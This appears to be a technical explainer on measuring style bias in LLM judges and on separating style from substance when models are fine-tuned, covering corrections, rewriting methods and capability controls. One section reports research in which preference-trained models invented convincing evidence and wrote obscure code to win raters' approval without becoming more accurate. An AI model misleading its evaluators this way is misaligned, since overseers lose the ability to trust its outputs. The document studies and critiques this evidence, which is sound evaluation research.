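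The other five judges, not shown in the table, all had perfect recall without correction. Their coefficients ranged from 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.63 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A judge can therefore have perfect recall and still be biased, as long as the bias is too small to push a correct answer out of the top five. Answers that differ less in quality would be a harder test.

The samples are small, especially for the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged only one pool each. The improvement was statistically significant for Llama and Qwen, which had ten pools each. The other three cheap judges had three or five pools each, too few for the exact test Xu and colleagues used to reach significance. Treating the five cheap judges as the sample gives an average gain of 24 points (p = 0.0005), but Xu and colleagues selected those judges for their bias.

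A simpler method, which removes the part of each answer's score that length predicts, achieved the same average recall across the biased judges, 85%. Showing each pair in both orders and taking the majority verdict left recall at 61%, because changing the order doesn't change which answer is elaborate.

### Checking the correction against trusted labels

One remedy is to collect a small set of comparisons with trustworthy verdicts, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the original does. The evaluator can then check whether the correction is useful for this judge, style feature and type of task without knowing the exact size of the style effect.

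Xu and colleagues tested the rule with five judges and 60 pools, drawing 100 sets of labels for each pool. With five labels, the rule wrongly enabled the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. The decisions within a pool aren't independent, so these results are still compatible with a failure in up to 6% of pools.

The rule was much less reliable at turning the correction on when it would help, doing so 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. With 40 labels, average recall on these pools was 76%, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. The 40 labels cost about $0.14 from a strong judge, ten times as much as all the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool. An evaluator can reuse the decision about whether to correct for similar pools, as long as the relation between style and quality stays the same.

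The labels must also be free of the bias being studied. Crowd workers who treat length as a sign of accuracy would tend to agree with a judge that does the same, and the rule would then reject a needed correction.

### The same content in two styles

The other remedy, paired rendering, changes the comparisons themselves. The evaluator presents the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, and the analysis gives both versions the same quality. When the judge compares them, the quality terms cancel:

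log-odds that the elaborate version wins = c + κ if it comes first, or c − κ if it comes second.

If the judge has no position preference and the elaborate version wins 73% of the time, the style effect is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This comparison would show which account of the earlier example is correct, because a terse version of the second answer would lose to the elaborate version 73% of the time under the first account, 50% under the second and 27% under the third.

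Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts with and without information about which versions had the same content. The table shows how much evidence the verdicts contained about the style effect, measured by how much the log-likelihood changed as the effect varied within 1 of its estimate.

| Contents, each in two styles | Comparisons per pool | Evidence, ignoring the pairing | Evidence, using the pairing |
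|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0 | 172.7 |

With the pairing, more comparisons improve the estimate. A strong prior that all answers are similar in quality can still distort it by also shrinking the style effect towards zero, but the analyst can now weaken that prior and let the verdicts determine the result.

Balancing the order isn't enough if the judge has a strong position preference. Liu and colleagues show that averaging verdicts over both orders makes a judge look less sensitive to differences in quality, and the same arithmetic applies to style. In log-odds, DeepSeek-chat had an estimated style effect of 1.00 and a preference of 2.40 for the second answer. With those values, an elaborate version would win 97% of the time in second place and 20% in first, an average of 58%. The log-odds of 58% are 0.33,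 a third of the true effect. Averaging the log-odds for the two orders (3.4 and −1.4) instead gives the correct value of 1.

Paired rendering measures how much a style changes verdicts, not whether the change is a bias. The estimate is specific to the judge, style and kind of content in the experiment, so using it to correct scores elsewhere assumes the effect is similar there.

Changing length experimentally doesn't isolate its effect if the content changes too. In the human comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers generated new answers to reverse this pattern and asked the same people to judge again. They concluded that their analysis still couldn't separate a bias towards length from real quality.

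*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* reports that fine-tuning changed how often a detector found disclosures in the model's answers. Adjusting for the answers' actual length over-corrected, because fine-tuning had also changed the length. The experimenters instead told the models to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared them by requested length. Varying the requested length reproduced most of the gap in disclosures, which shows that a change in length could produce most of the gap, but not that fine-tuning produced it that way. A longer answer has room for disclosures that a shorter one leaves out, so the experiment changed substance along with style. Paired rendering requires two versions that make the same claims, which is easier with a bank of prepared statements than with answers that a model has to rewrite.

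## Rewriting answers into a common style

Most evaluations start with answers that models have already written, rather than with prepared statements. To compare the substance of these answers, an evaluator can rewrite them all in one style before anyone judges them, a method called style normalisation. Because this changes the text that the judge reads, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate how much the judge likes length or headings.

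The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target style, such as plain paragraphs with no greetings or markdown.
2. Have a language model rewrite or summarise every answer in that style. The instructions tell it to keep each claim, each step of reasoning and each expression of certainty, and to add or correct nothing.
3. Check each new version against the original.
4. Give the new versions to the judge without revealing which model wrote the originals.

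In the pasta example, the attractive answer would become: "Water boils at a lower temperature because the air pressure is lower. Pasta cooks faster, so drain it two minutes early." This makes the mistake easier to notice. But a rewriter might change "faster" to "slower" to correct the mistake, and the judge would never see it.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used normalisation to compare research ideas from people and from a language model. A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style and format, and the first author checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the two sources apart were right 50% of the time, which suggests that few stylistic clues remained.

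Some normalisation prompts deliberately remove substance. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) rewrites sentences from peer reviews to hide whether a person or an AI wrote them, using prompts that forbid hedging. This may suit a study of authorship, but someone judging the reviews would need to know how certain the reviewer was. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) standardised the length and sections of research ideas, and also deleted notes in which its own system flagged unresolved design choices. No other source produced such notes, so judges who saw them might have penalised the system for disclosing these choices, but deleting the notes hid a real difference between the sources.

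### Two styles and two sets of content

With two styles instead of one, an evaluator can estimate how much of a fine-tuned model's lead comes from style and how much from substance. Suppose a judge compares four sets of answers with the same fixed baseline and gives these invented win rates:

| | Base model's style | Fine-tuned model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's content | 40% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned model's content | 47% | 60% |

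The fine-tuned model leads by 20 points. Switching from the base model's style to the fine-tuned model's style adds 14 points with the base model's content (54 − 40) and 13 with the fine-tuned model's content (60 − 47). Switching from the base model's content to the fine-tuned model's content adds 7 points in the base model's style (47 − 40) and 6 in the fine-tuned model's style (60 − 54). Style therefore accounts for 13 or 14 of the 20 points, and substance for 6 or 7.

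The two estimates of style's effect are close here, but they could differ widely. For example, if a confident style makes errors harder to notice, it will raise the score more when the content contains errors. The share due to style would then depend on which content the evaluator used, and an average would hide this.

Only two of the four sets contain original answers, so the result also depends on the rewriter. Suppose the rewriter corrected some of the base model's mistakes while changing the style, and these corrections account for 4 of the 54 points. Without them, the score would be 50. Style would then add 10 points to the base model's content instead of 14, and substance would add 10 points in the fine-tuned style instead of 6.

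### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson et al., 2024) describes a way to cancel some of these errors when estimating how much a reward model responds to an attribute such as length or sentiment. An answer is rewritten to remove the attribute, then rewritten again to restore it. RATE compares the rewards of these two rewrites, rather than comparing the first rewrite with the original, because a rewriter may also fix typos or tidy the grammar, and the reward model may respond to those changes.

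Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For an answer that originally has the attribute,

effect = R( Re(Re(y, 0), 1) ) − R( Re(y, 0) ).

For an answer that originally lacks it,

effect = R( Re(y, 1) ) − R( Re(Re(y, 1), 0) ).

RATE averages these differences over all the answers. The original's own reward never enters the calculation.

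The errors cancel on average under two conditions:

- The unintended changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it.
- The features that the rewriter changes by accident contribute separately to the reward, so their effect doesn't depend on the attribute or on the rest of the content.

Under the second condition, the reward is a sum, A(attribute, fixed content) + E(accidental features). The difference between the two rewrites is then

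[A(1, content) − A(0, content)] + [E(features with the attribute) − E(features without it)].

The first bracket is the effect of the attribute. The second bracket averages zero under the first condition, because the accidental features in both rewrites come from the same distribution. With a single rewrite, the second bracket would compare the original's typos with the rewriter's clean text, so it would not average zero.

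Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that shouldn't affect the reward: whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel and left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

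The first condition is harder to meet for length. A rewriter may invent an example when lengthening an answer or drop a qualification when shortening one. These changes won't cancel because they depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second condition fails if, for instance, a reward model penalises typos in formal answers but not in casual ones.

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers showed. They suggest that apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Such an artefact can't explain the results of the padding experiment, which changed many judge models' verdicts by adding text to the same wrong answer.

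Double rewriting helps measure the effect of style, but it doesn't restore substance that the rewriter has changed. In the two-by-two example, rewriting the corrected answers back into the base style would keep the corrections and give a win rate of 44%. This is 10 points below 54%, which is the correct effect of style. But the rewriter would still have removed the base model's mistakes, so the evaluator would still underestimate how much fine-tuning improved substance.

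### Warning the judge about style

An evaluator can avoid rewriting errors by leaving the text unchanged and giving the judge a description of its style. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for research ideas. Its small trained model, SciStyleExtractor, identifies an idea's style, estimates how far that style departs from neutral writing, and adds an instruction, such as not to reward verbosity. The judge receives this output with the original text.

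They tested it on 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers, each in 15 versions. Some versions changed the style, some changed the substance, and some combined weak substance with persuasive writing. Three measures describe a judge's performance:

- The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled idea and a simple paraphrase of it, so lower is better.
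- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gives a higher score to the version with better substance, such as a plain idea over one with a logical flaw.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscores a weak one in persuasive language.

The table shows the results for four general-purpose judges, without and with the warning. Each figure is an average over three settings with different background literature.

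| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| Average | 0.566 → 0.501 | 50.4% → 75.9% | 55.4% → 89.9% |

All four judges became better at recognising substance. The Style Bias Index improved slightly on average, but only the two smaller judges became less sensitive to style, while the two larger ones became more sensitive. A warning can make a judge overreact to style. When a general-purpose language model supplied the warnings instead of the trained extractor, the average index rose to 0.999.

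The Style Bias Index also counts as bias some judgments that may be correct. It includes scores for clarity, which style can improve. One of the "style-only" versions also states an idea's claims with greater certainty. This is a change of substance under the editor's test, so a judge may be right to give that version a lower score.

A judge with a low index can still be bad. In one setting, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of only 0.078 but scored zero on the other two measures. It probably gave nearly every idea the same score, and both measures count ties as failures. Ties may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored so far below 50% without the warning.

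### When restyling changes little

Normalisation can also show that style isn't the cause of a problem. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), judge models graded 224 solutions to mathematics problems by high-school students and 224 by language models. Gemini 3 Pro's marks differed from expert marks by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' solutions and 12.8% of the models' solutions. The students' less polished presentation was a plausible explanation for the difference.

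To test whether style caused the grading errors, Mao and colleagues took 72 student solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 88.9% of them and gave exactly the right mark to only 2.8%.

Presentation was therefore not the main cause of these errors. It may not explain the 11.1% that improved either, because a judge can give the same solution different marks, and solutions selected for large errors tend to do better when graded again. Regrading the unchanged solutions would have shown how much of the improvement was due to chance.

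Removing style can also expose a different bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied judges that prefer their own wrong answers to a rival's correct ones. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms reduced this tendency. Having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer in its own style should have removed more of the stylistic difference, but it strengthened the bias. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge chooses the one it agrees with.

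The choice of rewriter may also matter. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in a humorous style, and a measure of self-preference fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for the judge Qwen2.5-7B. It is safer to use a rewriter that is neither the judge nor one of the models being compared, but rewriting the answers can't correct a judge's factual errors.

### What rewriters change unasked

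Even an independent rewriter has a style of its own. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 personal stories and found that all three moved 13 features of style in the same direction. When asked to improve the stories, they cut contractions by 31% on average and increased commas by 67%. Asking them only to "rewrite" had much the same effect. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by only 32%.

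This shared tendency can help make all the answers look alike. It causes trouble in the two-by-two design, because a rewriter asked to imitate a base model may write more polished prose than the base model does. Passing the original answers through the same rewriter makes the four sets more comparable.

Some of the changes also affected substance. Words such as "because" became rarer, even when the prompt asked the models to preserve the author's voice. In an answer to a question, losing such a word can remove the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Van Nuenen used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, to measure how close the rewrites were in meaning to the originals, and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90. These scores don't show that every fact survived, since changing "slower" to "faster" in the pasta answer might barely lower them. But none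 of the prompts told the models to keep every claim, so stricter instructions might work better.

The target style can have further side effects, such as making concise answers seem less expert. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, found that a judge rated concise answers as more expert than neutral ones in only 25.6% of comparisons. Asking Llama 3 to be both concise and expert raised its win rate for expertise from 28% to 71%, but lowered its win rate for concision from 81% to 48%. In three of the five pairs of styles they tested, though, asking for both qualities improved both.

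These models wrote new answers instead of rewriting existing ones, so the effects may differ in size when a model rewrites. But a rewriter told to be brief faces a similar problem, because the details that make an answer seem expert are often part of its substance. The rewriter is less likely to remove them if the target style doesn't limit length.

### Do real differences survive?

If a rewriter obscures an important fact, a judge will find it harder to tell good answers from bad ones. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested for this with complaints about US financial companies. Two automated systems, GPT-4o-mini and Jev, decided what remedy each complainant should receive. GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the complaints in a plain, polite style, with instructions to preserve the strength and certainty of every fact, claim and request.

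For 200 complaints, Priest created a stronger version, which added a documented bank error and a financial loss, and a weaker one, which might blame the complainant. Fact retention compares how much these versions affected the decision before and after standardisation:

retention = (strong − weak, after rewriting) / (strong − weak, before rewriting).

Retention was 99% for GPT-4o-mini and 102% for Jev. When Priest used three standard styles and averaged the decisions, retention was 96% for both. Standardising the complaints therefore barely reduced the systems' response to important facts. But the factual differences were large, and the stronger version of a complaint moved GPT-4o-mini's decision by an average of 1.17 levels on a scale from 0 to 2. Rewriting would more easily erase a smaller difference, such as a missing qualification in an otherwise correct answer.

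Priest also had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compare standardised texts with their originals. At least one model flagged a material change in 6.5% of the texts, but both flagged a change in only 0.2%. Each had caught at least 98% of the deliberate changes to the facts, so they could detect obvious alterations. They agreed much less about subtle ones, which leaves the true error rate uncertain.

Standardising the text while keeping the facts didn't reliably remove the influence of style. Before standardisation, both systems gave slightly more generous decisions on complaints written in a college-educated style than on the same complaints in a high-school style. Standardisation cut this gap by 94% for GPT-4o-mini but reversed it for Jev, from +0.008 levels to −0.007. Decisions about different versions of the same complaint also didn't become detectably more consistent. Priest suggests that a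 standardised text is just another wording, and the systems remain sensitive to wording.

### What to report

A study that normalises answers should report enough for readers to judge whether the rewriting itself produced the result:

- The full prompt, the rewriting model, and the results with a second rewriter from another developer.
- How often the rewrites added, dropped or corrected a claim, or changed its certainty, with separate figures for each model's answers. People who know the subject should check a random sample.
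- What happened to failed rewrites. If a base model's most confused answers are the hardest to rewrite, discarding them will make the model look better than it is.
- How often the judge detects planted errors before and after rewriting, including small errors such as a missing qualification.
- Whether a reader or a classifier can still tell from the style which model wrote each answer.
- The judge's scores for the original answers, and for the same answers judged a second time, to show how much scores vary by chance.
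- In a two-by-two comparison, all four win rates with their uncertainty, and whether the original answers also went through the rewriter.

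## Testing whether capability improved

Rewriting answers into a common style still leaves a judge to decide which is better. When a task has checkable answers, an evaluator can skip the judge and count the correct ones. Headings and friendly greetings can't raise that count, but the reason for an increase may still be unclear. A fine-tuned model may score higher because it can solve more problems, because it now writes out its working, or because it puts its answer where the scoring program looks for it.

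### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported quality close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

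The copies had learned ChatGPT's style well. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA before fine-tuning gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time on a second attempt. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But scores on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding stayed flat or fell as the training data grew. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

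The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The crowd workers' ratings were a poor guide to factual accuracy. However, the table may exaggerate both the losses and the gains, because the test accepts only exact matches with a short reference answer. A model trained to chat may put the right name inside a sentence and score nothing, while a model trained on answers of a few words has been trained to produce the expected format. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

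These models are long obsolete, and later work showed that imitation can improve reasoning as well as style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, which record the attempts, checks and changes of approach the model writes before its final answer. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 48.9% to 57.0% on a coding test. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report a notable gain in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

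Part of the 2023 result still holds. Imitation helps mainly with the kinds of task in the training data. In the study by Li and colleagues, full fine-tuning on the R1 traces left general knowledge almost unchanged (74.1% before, 73.0% after) and lowered accuracy on multilingual mathematics from 42.3% to 33.7%. The starting model was also much stronger than LLaMA, so it may have had more ability for the traces to bring out.

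### Approval without accuracy

Gudibande and colleagues measured ratings and accuracy on different questions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both on the same answers, before and after preference training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes, with access to the story, to decide whether the choice was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and raters with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. Each task had 250 questions with known answers.

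The training reward came from a reward model built for the story task, a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, or, for programs, a check that the code passed the two easiest tests. Raters' errors include wrong answers they accepted and right answers they rejected. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
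|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Someone who tracked only approval would have concluded that preference training had made the models more capable.

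Training changed the answers in ways that made errors harder to find. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and the trained coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own simple tests. Laziness doesn't explain the raters' mistakes, because they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Invented evidence is a change of substance, so training changed more than the models' style. The change in substance raised approval without making the answers more correct.

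The experiment has a serious weakness, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether it was true.

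Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something else, such as the choice of language model, contributed to the original fall in accuracy. The test therefore doesn't fully support their view that the missing text caused the entire original failure.

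In a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in practice and that real raters can't check long articles in the time they have. But the raters in their study had the story, so the reward models worked with less information than the raters they stood in for. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the coding model, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect on programs.

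The study remains good evidence that approval can rise without accuracy improving when the reward can't detect errors, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training has this effect.

### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

Accuracy did rise in the reasoning experiments, but that doesn't show what the models learned from the traces. To find out, researchers can run a training ablation, in which they make several copies of a training set, damage one property in each, and train the same model separately on each copy. If damaging a property barely lowers the trained model's accuracy, the gain didn't depend much on that property.

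Li and colleagues did this with 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Reasoning keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
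| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. The model trained on wrong answers scored only 3.2 points lower than the one trained on correct traces, and most of that gap comes from three AIME problems out of 30. Shuffling the steps, by contrast, removed the whole gain.

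Even when 70% of digits are random, the right digit remains the best prediction. It appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the 70%), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the data no longer favour correct arithmetic, which would explain the collapse to 2.7%. Similarly, a trace that reaches a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. The ablations show that a model can learn from noisy content, but not that content is unimportant.

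"Structure" here means the order of the steps and whether each follows from the last. It is part of the reasoning, so it counts as substance. The keywords are closer to style, and they were neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain. Removing them lowered the score by 3.3 points. A model trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used such keywords 45 times as often as the original model, but was less accurate. Over 92% of the answers from models trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

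In *Style over Substance: Distilled Language Models Reason Via Stylistic Replication*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tried to produce traces that copied only the style of a reasoning model. They prompted GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, to work through four stages (framing the problem, exploring, verifying and combining the results) and to mark each change of direction with a phrase such as "Let me double-check". They then trained three models on either about 18,000 of these traces or the same number from DeepSeek R1.

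Training on the imitation traces improved models nearly as much as training on the real ones, and in some cases just as much. Either kind more than tripled the AIME score of an 8-billion-parameter model. Models trained on traces altered to reach wrong answers also outperformed the starting models. Lippmann and Yang conclude that the gains rely heavily on surface patterns.

But their prompt told GPT-4o to test intermediate results and consider other approaches, and a trace that does so contains real reasoning as well as a style. They also kept only traces with correct answers for the main comparison. Training a third group of models on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to the same problems would have shown how much the imitated pattern added.

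### Ten examples

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training data to ten examples per test. These are too few to teach much mathematics, so a large gain must come mostly from ability the base model already had. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
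| None (base model) | 37.8% |
| Worked solutions with correct answers | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Worked solutions with shuffled steps | 52.4% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

A leading model fine-tuned with far more effort scored 66.7%, according to its developers. Ten worked solutions with wrong answers reproduced about 86% of that model's lead over the base model. Much of the lead therefore did not come from better mathematical training.

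Shuffled steps helped here but not in the experiment by Li and colleagues, probably because the starting models differed. A base model improves with any example of how to set out an answer, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already do that, so only better reasoning could improve it.

Yang and colleagues describe the improvement as learning a format, but the format is a step-by-step solution, and the model trained on answers alone did far worse than the base model. Writing out the steps evidently helps the model reach the right answer.

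### When form is part of the ability

A habit such as checking each result is both a writing style and a way to solve problems. In a trace, "Wait, let me check" is style if the model then continues as before. If a real check follows and catches a mistake, the check is substance, with or without the phrase. An evaluator can delete the phrase and keep the check, as in the keyword ablation, but removing the check changes the reasoning.

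*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes the same overlap. A model trained on DeepSeek R1's traces used human-sounding phrases and logical connectors about as often as R1 did. R1's way of reasoning was probably already more effective, so copying it could make the model both sound more like R1 and answer more accurately.

A new form can also lower accuracy. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that polished solutions from a stronger model often got higher quality scores than a small model's own solutions but could be worse for training it. The paper suggests that the stronger model's way of writing was harder for the small model to learn. Qwen models lost their usual mathematical notation and layout after training on a Llama model's answers, and *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* similarly argues that they reason poorly in an unfamiliar style.

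Models can also learn the form of reasoning without the judgement behind it. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared 14 models and found that the reasoning models used as teachers wrote more on problems that people find harder (a correlation of 0.64). Models trained on the teachers' reasoning traces copied their length but largely lost the link between length and difficulty.

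### The right answer in the wrong place

Many mathematics tests use a parser, a program that extracts the final answer, for example from inside a "\boxed{}" command. A base model may solve the problem but leave out the command, or give the answer and then continue with an invented second problem. The parser may then find nothing or extract the wrong number.

If the parser never credits a wrong answer by accident, then

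score = P(answer is correct) × P(parser finds it, given that it is correct).

Suppose a base model solves 60% of the problems but the parser finds only two thirds of its correct answers, so it scores 40%. If fine-tuning teaches the model only to put its answers where the parser finds them, the score rises to 60% even though the model solves no more problems.

A model may also fail because it guesses immediately instead of working through the problem. A better parser won't help then, because the answer itself is wrong. Scores alone don't distinguish this failure from a correct answer placed where the parser missed it, so an evaluator should read a sample of each model's failures and report how many contained a correct answer.

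If a prompt asks for a particular format, that format counts as substance, so ignoring it is a fault. An evaluator should report the fault as a failure to follow instructions, not as a mathematical error.

### Controls for a claim about capability

No single comparison rules out all these explanations. The table lists six controls and a false conclusion that each prevents.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
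|---|---|
| A well-prompted base model | Fine-tuning created an ability that a good prompt could have brought out. |
| A copy of the base model tuned on style alone | The gain came from the lessons in the training data, when practice in the format would have produced it. |
| Equal preparation of all models before the test | A model is more capable because it is more familiar with the kind of test. |
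| Automatically checked answers | A more convincing model is more often right. |
| Equal token budgets | A model reasons better, when it only reasons for longer. |
| Several samples per question | A lucky run is an improvement, or a more reliable model can solve problems its base model never could. |

One prompt isn't enough to measure what the base model can do. Yang and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised its score on an Olympiad test from 16.6% to 29.8% but cut its score on grade-school problems from 57.7% to 28.1%. An evaluator who tried only this prompt on the easier problems would greatly overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. It is better to try several prompts, including a longer one such as URIAL's, and choose among them using questions that aren't in the test. The fine-tuned model's prompt should be chosen the same way.

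The training answers for the copy tuned on style alone should match the full training set in length, layout and tone but teach nothing about the task. For a mathematics test, they could be answers about history or cooking. Worked solutions with wrong answers are a weaker control because they still demonstrate how to reason. If the style-tuned copy gains 15 points and the fully tuned model gains 20, style and general practice in answering could explain all but 5 points of the full gain. Some of the 15 points may still be real improvement, if the copied layout helps the model reason.

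### Preparing every model for the test

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave all models the same preparation before testing them. Earlier versions of this idea trained each model on example answers, but the result depended heavily on the examples. On one mathematics test, changing the training set moved the same model's accuracy by more than 16 points. Wang and Heckel instead used reinforcement learning in two steps:

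1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format.
2. It attempts the test questions several times each, without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when it agrees with its own most common answer.

Before this preparation, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared, except that models trained on DeepSeek R1's traces kept a consistent lead. This suggests that those models had gained something that brief preparation couldn't provide.

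Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may reflect familiarity with the task. But the preparation does more than teach a format. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are spread over many different values, its most common answer is the correct one. Rewarding that answer could raise its accuracy well above 40%. The base model may catch up partly because this training makes it more reliable, which is a real improvement. The original 27-point gap also comes from scores reported in different papers, so differences in testing may have contributed to it.

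In a check for overfitting, models did almost as well on the half of the questions they hadn't practised on. Giving models the same practice is therefore a fair way to test which will be better after it. Someone who plans to use the models as they are needs their scores from before the practice.

### Longer answers and repeated attempts

Training on reasoning traces makes a model write much longer answers. After training on the 4,618 correct traces, the model in Li and colleagues' study used an average of 15,902 tokens on each AIME problem, up from 825. On OlympiadBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems, the average rose from 1,275 tokens to 8,616, about seven times as many.

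Li and colleagues also gave the original models several attempts at each OlympiadBench problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 to 16 attempts, the original models matched the versions trained on long traces, so much of the gain might come from the extra text. But this comparison favours the original models, because it picks out their correct attempts using an answer key that a user wouldn't have, while the trained models give only one answer. A fairer test would give both models the same total number of tokens and choose the original model's answer by majority vote.

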